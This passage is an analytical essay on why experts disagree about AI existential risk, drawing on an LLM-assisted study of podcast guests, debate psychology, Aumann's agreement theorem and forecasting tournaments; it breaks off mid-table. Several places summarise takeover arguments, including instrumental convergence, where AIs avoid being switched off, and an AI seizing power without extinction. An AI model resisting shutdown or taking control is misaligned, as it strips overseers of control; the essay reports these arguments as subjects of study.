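Participants tend to remember the most annoying misunderstandings, so their examples don't show how common misunderstandings are. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, three researchers at business schools, tried to count them in the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*. They used 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them, adding premises the guest had left unsaid. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision.

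The researchers next paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as contradictory, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. Guests who sounded opposed about existential risk therefore usually did disagree, whereas the same test found contradictions in only 37% of opposed pairs about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships.

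The models identified the clashing premises in each contradictory pair and sorted the clashes into five types. They also checked whether each clash would disappear if the guests settled another one. If it wouldn't, it is a root disagreement. The examples in the table come from LeCun, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, and from the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the danger.

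| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | If some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was true) | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (implied by Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
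| Evaluative (what is good, bad or desirable) | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (what a term covers) | Claims that nobody can test are religious speculation rather than science (Andreessen) | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The last two columns would match if guests disagreed equally often about everything they brought up. They disagreed far more than that about causes and forecasts, and far less about present facts. Only 4% of the disagreements came from definitions. The method can find more of these, since they made up 10.4% of disagreements about relationships with AI, where guests differed over what counts as real human connection (though that sample was small).

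LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed on seven points. In the models' analysis, these came from three underlying disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs can contain rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

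To see what the causal disagreements had in common, the models grouped the arguments by mechanism, and the researchers matched the two sides' lists by hand. They concluded that the underlying split is between design and emergence. People who see AI as designed expect its makers to be able to anticipate and control what it does. Some of them argue that evolution gave humans a desire to dominate, and that AI will lack it because nobody has a reason to put it there. People who see AI as emergent expect its abilities and failures to go beyond what anyone foresaw. Their most common argument, made by 12 guests, was that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would compete with humanity or push it aside.

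The word "designed" could easily start a verbal dispute of its own. Developers choose a network's structure, its training data and the score that training improves, but they don't write its behaviour line by line. Both camps can accept that description. Even without the word "designed", they would still disagree about whether those choices let developers determine what an AI ends up pursuing, which is a causal question that experiments on AI systems can help answer.

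### What the count could miss

The 4% figure doesn't measure how much of the dispute is verbal. The models recorded a clash only when two guests made incompatible claims about the same proposition, which doesn't happen in a purely verbal dispute. If a model detected the difference in meaning, it should have left the case out; otherwise, it would probably have classified the clash under causes or facts.

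Something like this may have happened with LeCun and Yampolskiy. In the models' summary, LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are "manageable", and Yampolskiy that it is impossible to guarantee permanent safety. These conclusions are compatible as summarised, although the models classified them as incompatible. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.01% a year, the chance would be about 1% over a century, which some people would call manageable, and about 63% over ten thousand years, so permanent safety could not be guaranteed. The two men do disagree about a lot more than this.

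The guests also spoke in separate interviews, so they could not ask each other what they meant. As Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, clarification in a real exchange can dissolve some disagreements and open up others. Another limitation is that language models classified the disagreements. On existential risk, both working models found the same clash 74% of the time and placed it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the sorting of disagreements into types. There is also less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, since all 9,182 come from 193 conclusions. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error, and causes and forecasts still made up a clearly larger share of the disagreements than of the premises.

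The forecasting study tested the effect of vocabulary more directly by giving both groups the same definition of an existential catastrophe, and their forecasts remained far apart. This is the best evidence that differences in meaning explain little of the gap between the camps' probabilities. Differences in meaning do more to explain what went wrong in the Munk Debate, where the motion had no agreed meaning, and why people like Shah spent hours working out what an opponent had claimed.

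Differences in values also seem to explain little of the gap, at least in the reasons people give. They account for 11.1% of root disagreements, and the moral share is smaller still because that figure includes disputes over standards of evidence, like Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof. Values made up a larger share, 16%, of all clashes, root or not, which suggests that people often disagree about what is desirable because they already disagree about what will happen. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* makes a similar argument about policy, suggesting that opponents of regulation generally don't expect AI to be that big a deal. That is too simple for Andreessen's camp. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies, which sounds like a clash of values, and according to Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every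 AI argument*, these accelerationists expect enormous benefits from AI and consider speeding it up a moral imperative.

Cosmos Institute argues instead that temperament drives much of the disagreement. People differ in whether they trust formal arguments or accumulated practice, and in whether they treat uncertainty as a reason to act or to wait. As evidence, it notes that opinions on separate questions tend to go together. For example, people who want early regulation often believe that an intelligent system could have any goal. But that belief is itself a good reason to want early regulation, so the two would go together even among people of the same temperament.

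A count of stated reasons can't rule this explanation out. People who dislike regulation may find reassuring forecasts easier to believe, and cautious people may find frightening ones easier. If they then argue entirely in forecasts, *Why They Disagree* would record a disagreement about forecasts. Values and temperament could therefore influence beliefs about AI more than the 11% figure indicates, but an opponent who hears only the forecasts can't address them.

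## The view that conceding in public costs too much

A debater may also hold firm for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who has warned of extinction for twenty years, or has dismissed the idea in front of thousands of people, might lose reputation, friends and perhaps a job by changing their mind.

Having a lot to lose by conceding in public could prevent convergence in two ways. A debater might privately be persuaded by the other side and refuse to admit it. Or the stakes might shape what the debater sincerely believes, so they have no change of mind to admit. Accusations of bad faith usually imply concealment, but most of the psychological evidence is about sincere belief.

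### What a debater stands to lose

Harford (2022), in *How to really change someone's mind*, compares formal debate to professional wrestling, because the audience picks a side and enjoys the show. Audiences voted at both the Munk Debate and Shapira's event in Berkeley. A speaker who concedes that the opponent has a good point is likely to lose votes, even if the concession is useful to the discussion.

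A concession in a recorded debate stays on the record. Three months before the Munk Debate, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio signed it and LeCun publicly rejected it, so any of the three would have had to contradict himself to concede. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that self-criticism can look thoughtful or like flip-flopping, the label that George W. Bush successfully attached to John Kerry in 2004.

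A forecaster can avoid that label by reinterpreting the forecast. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe forecasters who defend a failed prediction as fundamentally right but "just off on timing". Yudkowsky, talking to Ngo, defended his 2008 argument about self-improving AI in much this way. Such a defence can be true, so it doesn't by itself show that the forecaster is protecting a reputation.

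Loyalty to a camp adds to the pressure not to concede. Tetlock and Mellers mention fund managers who copy each other's forecasts because nobody can fire all of them. A sceptic or concerned researcher who shares their camp's forecast has similar protection, and loses it by conceding alone. Byrnes came to suspect that concern for status also lay behind arguments about which AI problem deserves attention, such as Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He suggested that arguing for a cause raises the status of the people associated with it, and that when one group gains status, another loses it. This reasoning would apply to his own side as well.

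People in both camps have accused their opponents of holding views that benefit them financially. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen used the example of Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He wrote that people who take a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI companies, so the same reasoning would discount his reassurances. A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 logs remarked that many people's jobs and funding rely on Yudkowsky's arguments being false. The remark was partly aimed at alignment researchers, whose projects would look much less useful if he were right about how hard alignment is.

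The title of Alexander's essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* rejects another version, in which companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. An AI company has a motive to exaggerate the danger, because that makes its product sound powerful, but it also has a motive to deny the danger to avoid regulation. Since the company's interests could explain either statement, they don't explain much about why a particular employee makes one of them.

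### Experiments on defending a stated view

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it in 1999. Tetlock explained to Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve people's judgement. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to justify anything they have already said or done. They then try to anticipate objections. People who have to answer for something they can't take back spend most of their effort finding reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong, which Tetlock calls bolstering.

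Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 people for their views on four issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their answers to another participant in a recorded conversation, and were led to believe that this person was liberal or conservative, or knew nothing about the person's views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half did so afterwards.

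The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who wrote that some crimes deserve it, but that courts can convict innocent people, scored 3. The table gives the average scores.

| Expected listener | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
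| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to be questioned by a stranger thought in a more balanced way if they had not yet taken a position, and in a less balanced way if they had. Taking a position did not narrow people's thinking when they expected no questions. This supports the idea that public commitments narrow thinking because they are public. Participants who had not yet taken a position also moved their stated views towards those of a liberal or conservative listener, while those who had did not move significantly.

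People who debate AI in public are nearly always in the unfavourable condition, since most had published their conclusions years before and knew what their opponents thought. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about them. Its participants wrote down their thoughts before any conversation, so it shows how people prepare to meet an opponent rather than how they respond. The drop after committing was also modest, between 0.17 and 0.32 points. A balanced view also isn't always accurate, since on some questions one side is right.

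Later research is more favourable to accountability in general. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, reports many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. This is compatible with bolstering, which concerns people who have already committed themselves. Some of the reported benefits may not hold up, though. A 2009 study found that accountability makes people less prone to an irrational fear of losses, but Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found no such effect in two experiments. They were not testing bolstering, but their result is a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment in this field.

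### How arguing changes private beliefs

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber offer a more general explanation of why arguers don't change their positions. They propose that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. Collecting only supporting evidence therefore helps an advocate, though it is a poor way to reason alone. They conclude that skilled arguers look for support for their views and not for the truth. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* disputes the evolutionary claim, arguing that persuading others to share one's beliefs is not always an advantage. The bias could still exist even if that objection is right.

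Under this theory, two biased advocates can still reach the truth together if people judge other people's arguments better than their own. Groups often solve logic puzzles that most of their members can't solve alone. But anyone can check the answer to a logic puzzle once somebody has found it. The AI debaters had no answer they could check this way, and on stage they were addressing the audience more than each other.

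The best test of how advocacy affects belief comes from student debating tournaments, where organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such tournaments. Debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare after learning their side, and completed surveys just before and just after the debate. The researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, each of which would help one side. For the motion to regret freedom of movement in the EU, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of the Britons in a certain poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in open borders. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize, which gave debaters a reason to report what they believed.

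Before anyone had spoken, debaters on the two sides differed by 7 percentage points in how likely they thought facts favoring one side were to be true. After an hour of argument the gap was about 5 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. At the two online tournaments, the number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they had been listening. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The effect on factual beliefs was about half as large among more experienced debaters, but they were just as overconfident about the strength of their side's case.

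The debaters also had their own political opinions, which the random draw often forced them to argue against. Before the debates, those whose politics matched a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it. Afterwards, the gap was only 1.4 points. The same hour of argument seemed to shrink these political disagreements, which nobody had to defend, while the disagreements created by the draw mostly survived. The explanation predicts this pattern, although each figure is uncertain by about three points either way.

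People also read evidence differently when they know which side they are on. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated a settlement in an invented court case. Their predictions of the judge's award were about $25,000 further apart when they learned their roles before reading the case file than when they learned them afterwards. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, a 2019 replication found the same effect at about half the size.

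These experiments suggest that a debater who never concedes may not be hiding any doubts. But they don't show that advocacy could open a gap as wide as the one over AI. At the online tournaments, the two sides' average answers were 51.5% and 60.5%, so one side's odds were about 1.4 times the other's. For a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned opponent at 20%, the ratio is 208. Years of advocacy presumably shift beliefs more than fifteen minutes of preparation does, but nobody has measured how much more. Participants in AI debates also chose their sides, so they probably held much of their belief before they began arguing for it.

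### Movement where little was at stake

The evidence is mostly against the idea that debaters changed their minds and hid it. If they had, they should have changed their estimates more where nobody could hold it against them, but participants in the anonymous forecasting study hardly changed theirs. At the Harvard talk, the self-described experts only had to fill in a survey, and most kept their estimate. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent hours looking for something to bet on, which would be odd if either had secretly come to agree with the other.

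People also conceded points on the record, as Yudkowsky did about the Covid lockdowns and Hanson did about the arrival of human intelligence. These concessions were easy to make because neither man had to give up his main conclusion. Hinton and Bengio did give up theirs. Both had spent decades developing the methods behind today's AI, and in 2023 both began to warn that it might end in catastrophe. Hinton said he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. His job seems to have limited what he said more than what he believed.

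The other version, in which the stakes shape sincere belief, survives these tests more easily, because people would report the same beliefs in an anonymous survey. It predicts that people without a stake will change their views more. The newcomers at Harvard did, but they were also hearing the arguments for the first time, which could explain the difference equally well.

The superforecasters in the forecasting study are a better test of this view. Few of them would have lost a job or a grant if AI had turned out to be dangerous. They had a reputation for accuracy to protect, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Their opponents worked in the field and had far more at stake professionally. If careers were the main obstacle, the superforecasters should have changed their forecasts a lot while the experts kept theirs, and that did not happen.

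A defender of this view could say that the superforecasters had grown loyal to their own side or to their usual methods. But an explanation that includes such loyalties can account for anyone who fails to change their mind, so no transcript could count against it. Career and funding pressures probably made some debaters more stubborn, especially on stage, but they can't be the main reason for the lack of convergence.

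### What a motive says about a belief

Even a proven motive would not show who is right about AI. A fire-alarm salesman has a financial interest in saying that houses burn down, but the claim is still true. A motive does change how much a listener can learn from the fact that someone holds a view.

To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher with no stake would warn of catastrophe 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. The warning should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by 80 ÷ 20, or four. If a researcher whose salary depends on the danger would give the warning 95% of the time if it were real and 90% if it were not, the warning should multiply the odds by only about 1.06. That makes it almost worthless as testimony, but it is not evidence of safety. A warning against the speaker's own interests can be stronger evidence than a neutral one. If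 an executive would warn against the company's own product 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it were not, the warning should multiply the odds by eight.

None of this applies to an argument that listeners can check, since a proof is valid no matter who pays the mathematician. It matters much more for tacit judgements, where the speaker's record and interests are most of what listeners have to go on.

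## The view that so little movement is normal

People rarely talk a committed opponent out of a political, religious or scientific view, so the AI debates may have gone the way such debates usually go. If so, the reason Hanson and Yudkowsky finished about where they started has nothing to do with AI in particular. But Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, which both men knew well, makes disagreement look much stranger than it does in everyday life.

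### Why two people should not agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would assign before learning anything. He proved that if their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. This is a strong condition, but two people meet it if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

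Suppose Ann and Bob find a coin that may be biased, and both start by thinking that every degree of bias is equally likely. With this prior, the chance of heads on the next toss is the number of heads seen plus one, divided by the number of tosses seen plus two. Each tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads and says 2/3, while Bob gets tails and says 1/3. If they know that each had one toss, each can work out the other's result from the number they gave, and both move to 1/2.

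Agreeing is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Ann would also say 2/3 after three heads and a tail, so Bob can't tell from her number how much evidence she has, and he may lean towards his own number. But Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing revised numbers, they will end up with the same one.

Another of his examples, retold here with boxes, shows how bare numbers can do this. A key is in one of four equally likely boxes, and the question is whether it is in box 1 or box 4. The key is in box 1. Ann learns that it is in box 1 or 2, so she gives a probability of 1/2. Bob learns only that it isn't in box 4, so he gives 1/3. Each knows what kind of clue the other received and could have worked out the other's number in advance, but Bob couldn't be sure that Ann knew his number. Once he announces it, she knows that box 4 is empty. If she had been choosing between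 boxes 3 and 4, her probability would now drop to zero. It stays at 1/2, so Bob can rule out box 3 and raises his own to 1/2.

In another version of the coin example, Bob has a different prior and starts out as suspicious as if he had already seen eight tails in a row. Before any tosses, he puts the chance of heads at 10% and Ann puts it at 50%. They toss once each, get one head and one tail, and tell each other everything. Ann now says 50% and Bob says 17%. Neither has made a mistake or withheld anything, and further talk won't bring them closer, though more tosses would. After a hundred tosses, half of them heads, Bob would say 46%. People who argue about AI catastrophe can't repeat the experiment, and they may have different priors because they started from different reference classes.

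Researchers disagree about whether a different prior is a good excuse for not converging. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argued that people have no basis for favouring their own prior unless they think its source was better at tracking the truth than the sources of other people's priors. If Bob got his suspicion from his upbringing, he should ask why his upbringing taught him more about coins than Ann's did. By contrast, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic. They add that even after a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate together, people often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile.

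Aumann also suggested that disagreement can persist because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases, in which case they won't take each other's estimates at face value.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky thought their disagreement showed

Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen had applied the theorem to everyday arguments in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004), which thanks Yudkowsky in its acknowledgements. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they explain that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. So when the 2008 debate stalled, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that their failure to agree needed explaining, and they wrote several posts about it.

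In the posts he and Yudkowsky exchanged that December, Hanson wrote that most AI researchers and growth economists would expect far slower growth in an AI's abilities than Yudkowsky did. He asked what Yudkowsky knew that they didn't, and why he couldn't tell them if he had such revolutionary clues. He also hinted at a motive, calling the rapid-growth scenario "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", whose deep insights would be worth more than ever.

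Yudkowsky thought the real reasons had not come out on either side. In "True Sources of Disagreement" he wrote that each person has to dig out their own, because nobody can see into someone else's head. He had exhausted himself on a walk trying to work out why he believed what he did about how far AI depends on large insights. His guess about Hanson was that an economist fills his models with "black boxes", agents much like people but cheaper, and never asks what happens when someone redesigns what is inside. (Hanson replied that he had discussed faster minds, and that any model usable for forecasting has to leave out detail.)

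Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson's real objection was the one he stated, that Yudkowsky's concepts were "unvetted". He thought Hanson's own paper on machine workers was no better tested. He suspected that Hanson disliked his conclusions for other reasons and therefore demanded more evidence for them. He saw a likely source of emotion in Hanson's description of a safe superintelligence as "a God to rule us all". He granted that Hanson could suspect him of the same kind of resistance.

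Two days later, in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky showed how this kind of distrust keeps a disagreement going. Suppose you tell a fully rational person that you are 80% sure a fair coin landed heads, and they reply that they now put it at 25%. Your odds were 4 to 1 for heads and theirs are 3 to 1 for tails, so if your sources are independent, they must have had evidence of 12 to 1 for tails. You should accept their 25%. But suppose they think you are overconfident and count your evidence as only 2 to 1. Then their own evidence was only 6 to 1 for tails. If you consider the discount unfair, you will combine your full 4 to 1 for heads with their 6 to 1 for tails and arrive at 40%. (The post gives 57%, which doesn't follow from its other numbers.) You are now at 40% and they are at 25% because you disagree about how far to trust your judgment.

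He listed three reasons people give for continuing to disagree: the other side's arguments are clearly flawed, the other side clearly hasn't taken in the arguments against its view, or the other side clearly trusts itself too much. He noted that creationists say all three about scientists, and he expected such arguments to end in "psychoanalysis and noise" in practice. Hanson answered that if you knew an opponent kept disagreeing only when one of these conditions clearly applied, you would take their persistence as a sign that it did, and back off. To keep disagreeing, you also have to believe that they would persist without such good grounds.

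Each man did believe roughly that about the other, so the theorem didn't apply to them. They also didn't meet its other condition, because Hanson was still guessing at Yudkowsky's probability. Their failure to agree therefore doesn't show that either was dishonest. But the theorem does rule out the possibility that they could fully trust each other's reasoning, share a prior, and still differ.

### Scientists who tested their disagreements together

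Adversarial collaborations in other sciences are a natural comparison, because the opponents agree on a test in advance and then collect new data. Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark searched for such projects in 2022 and contacted all 87 participants in 18 of them. The topics included regret, stereotypes and whether horizontal eye movements affect memory. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects answered, 24 in a survey and the rest in interviews.

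*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether either side had shifted its beliefs by the end of their collaboration. Ten reported a shift (the 34% mentioned earlier), seven reported none and twelve said it was complicated. One participant thought that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent had not moved enough.

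This supports the view that little movement is normal. The scientists had chosen to work with their opponents and had new evidence that both sides had helped design, yet they rarely gave up their theories. The sample probably exaggerates how open people are, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. But small shifts may have been the right response. An arbiter of several projects reported never having seen anyone change their mind entirely, and added that the results hadn't warranted it, since both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

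The 34% doesn't show that scientists converge more often than AI debaters, because it counts people who recalled a shift of any size, by themselves or by their opponent, and the researchers didn't measure beliefs before and after. The AI forecasting study recorded probabilities. By the same loose standard used for the scientists, some AI debaters would count too. Ngo, for instance, expected to move some way towards Yudkowsky's view after their September conversation, which sounds like "it was complicated". The scientists also argued about narrow questions that an experiment could address within a few years.

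### Disputes about how to settle a dispute

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) gives a philosophical reason to expect some arguments to fail. He points out that people can argue only because they already agree about a great deal. Two people who disagree about which baseball player hit more triples last year can settle it with a record book they both trust. If one of them questioned whether record books can be trusted at all, they would have little agreement left to argue from.

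Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the basic commitments that frame people's arguments. His example is racial quotas. Opponents and supporters can agree on all the history and statistics, but opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups have them too. He thinks no argument can settle such a dispute, even between careful and unbiased people, and that only persuasion is left. He doesn't claim that deep disagreements are common, and he distinguishes them from cases where someone is just pig-headed.

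Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to this when they looked for a referee. Hanson said most readers couldn't judge whose model was better tested, but specialists in economic growth could. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't necessarily trust them, because their profession had never had to deal with nonhuman minds. He asked about James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, and when Yudkowsky asked whether Jones already knew the issue, Hanson said Jones had seen and liked his growth paper. They settled for an emailed opinion. It could hardly have ended the argument, since Hanson's evidence came from economics and Yudkowsky had already questioned whether economists could judge the issue.

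*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found a similar split in how they think about the technology. Some see AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent, and this is associated with their views on when AGI should be developed. But experts who knew less about AI safety also tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Their lower estimates may come from unfamiliarity, which argument can correct, although people who think the risk is small also have less reason to read about it.

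In Fogelin's account, deep disagreements survive agreement on all the facts. The AI debates fit this part of his account badly. In 2013 Hanson wrote that ideas from economics should guide thinking about AI "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth", so he accepted that events could change which concepts to use. Christiano and Yudkowsky also named events that would count against their own views. Turner and Wright (2005) separate Fogelin's claim that argument can't resolve some disputes from his stronger claim that nothing rational can. Only the first claim seems plausible for AI, since people can still watch what AI systems do even if they can't persuade each other.

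Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), rejects the stronger claim. He imagines two people who disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, then find that two equally good encyclopedias give different winners. Neither can reasonably stick to their answer just because they read one book first. Both should suspend judgement until they learn more, which ends their disagreement even though the question is still open. Feldman thinks the same holds for basic commitments. The evidence supports them, counts against them or does neither, and people who have compared all their evidence should respond to it in the same way. Henderson (2020) suggests another reading of Fogelin, in which his main concern is the role of common ground in argument, and Feldman's solution doesn't supply any.

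Feldman's objection is a useful warning that normal stubbornness may still be unreasonable. But his advice is hard to follow when the dispute is about a probability. He says that people can also resolve a disagreement by adopting the same degree of belief, without saying which one. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned opponent at 20% decide to meet in the middle. Averaging their percentages gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. That is a large difference for anyone deciding how much caution AI requires, so the two would have good reason to argue about which average to use.

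### What would show that AI is different

Counting the AI debates that ended without convergence can't show whether so little movement is normal, because nobody knows how often committed opponents usually converge. If one pair in ten normally ended up much closer, ten independent debates would all fail to produce convergence about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so that result would be unremarkable. If the normal rate were 34%, all ten would fail less than 2% of the time, and AI would look like a special case. The recorded debates also count as fewer than ten independent ones, since Yudkowsky took part in four of the exchanges listed at the start.

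A fair test of this view would compare the AI debaters with opponents on other subjects who start equally far apart, know as much about their subject, argue for as long, and disagree about a question that nobody can check for decades. Researchers would record each person's probability before and after the debate, then compare how much of the gap each pair closed, measured in odds. If the AI debaters closed about as much of the gap as the others, the other explanations could still be correct, but they wouldn't explain anything peculiar to AI. Reputations and disputes over the burden of proof may keep opponents apart on nuclear power or the minimum wage in the same way.

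It would be better still to have the same people debate both AI and another long-range danger, such as nuclear war. People who choose to debate AI in public may be unusually stubborn, and a comparison with different people couldn't show whether the stubbornness or the subject kept them apart. If opponents started equally far apart on both subjects but moved closer only on nuclear war, that would be strong evidence against the view that so little movement is normal.

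## Did the sides fail to understand each other?

If opponents disagreed mostly because they used words differently or had never heard each other's best arguments, their forecasts should move closer together once they understood each other. If they trusted different comparisons or had reputations to protect, each could state the other's case perfectly and still disagree. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute help to tell these possibilities apart, because their participants had to explain their reasons and put numbers on their beliefs.

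### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They worked through four stages and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

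The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also gloomier about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. Even so, the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near future.

Critics suspected that the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that they could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also said he was unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought otherwise. Another participant, Damien Laird,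 saw engagement decline.

### Eight weeks of supervised argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up study of April and May 2023, which the researchers designed partly to test these criticisms. They recruited the 11 sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the 11 concerned participants, a group of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

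The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency in three one-hour sessions. Both groups argued on a private forum, where moderators picked out the main disagreements and stepped in when a discussion turned combative. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

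Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The table shows how the forecasts changed.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
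|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Measured in doublings of the odds, the gap shrank by only about 8%, from 8.4 to 7.7. The sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group.

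Fifteen of the 22 changed their forecasts for some reason other than correcting a typo. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a smaller share of scientists, 34%, recalled a shift. But many of the forecast changes had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public, since GPT-4 had just come out and politicians were starting to take AI risk seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, the largest change in the study. Another of the six had found that earlier human species fared somewhat better after *Homo sapiens* arrived than the participant had thought.

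A fifth participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions made it seem more likely that an AI could take over without driving humanity extinct. This counts as movement towards the sceptics, but the participant had not become more confident that people would stay in control. Under the same definition, someone who is nearly certain that AI will take power but leave most people alive could give a forecast as low as a sceptic's.

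Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One sceptic thought that events in the next seven years were about 50% likely to change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that their current forecast must therefore be too low, and multiplied it by ten. Another raised theirs after noticing that the definition included a collapse that leads to extinction much later, then lowered it part of the way after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of humanity. One of the four who lowered their forecasts made a large cut, then doubled the result because most other participants' forecasts were higher, but still ended well below their starting figure.

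### Could each side state the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the gap. The groups might not have engaged with or understood each other, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, about what will happen later, or about matters much broader than AI.

At the end, everyone was asked in a survey for the three best arguments on each side, as a check on understanding. The next table compares each group's main arguments for its own view with the other group's version of them. One of these arguments is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

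| Whose case | Their own version | The other side's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
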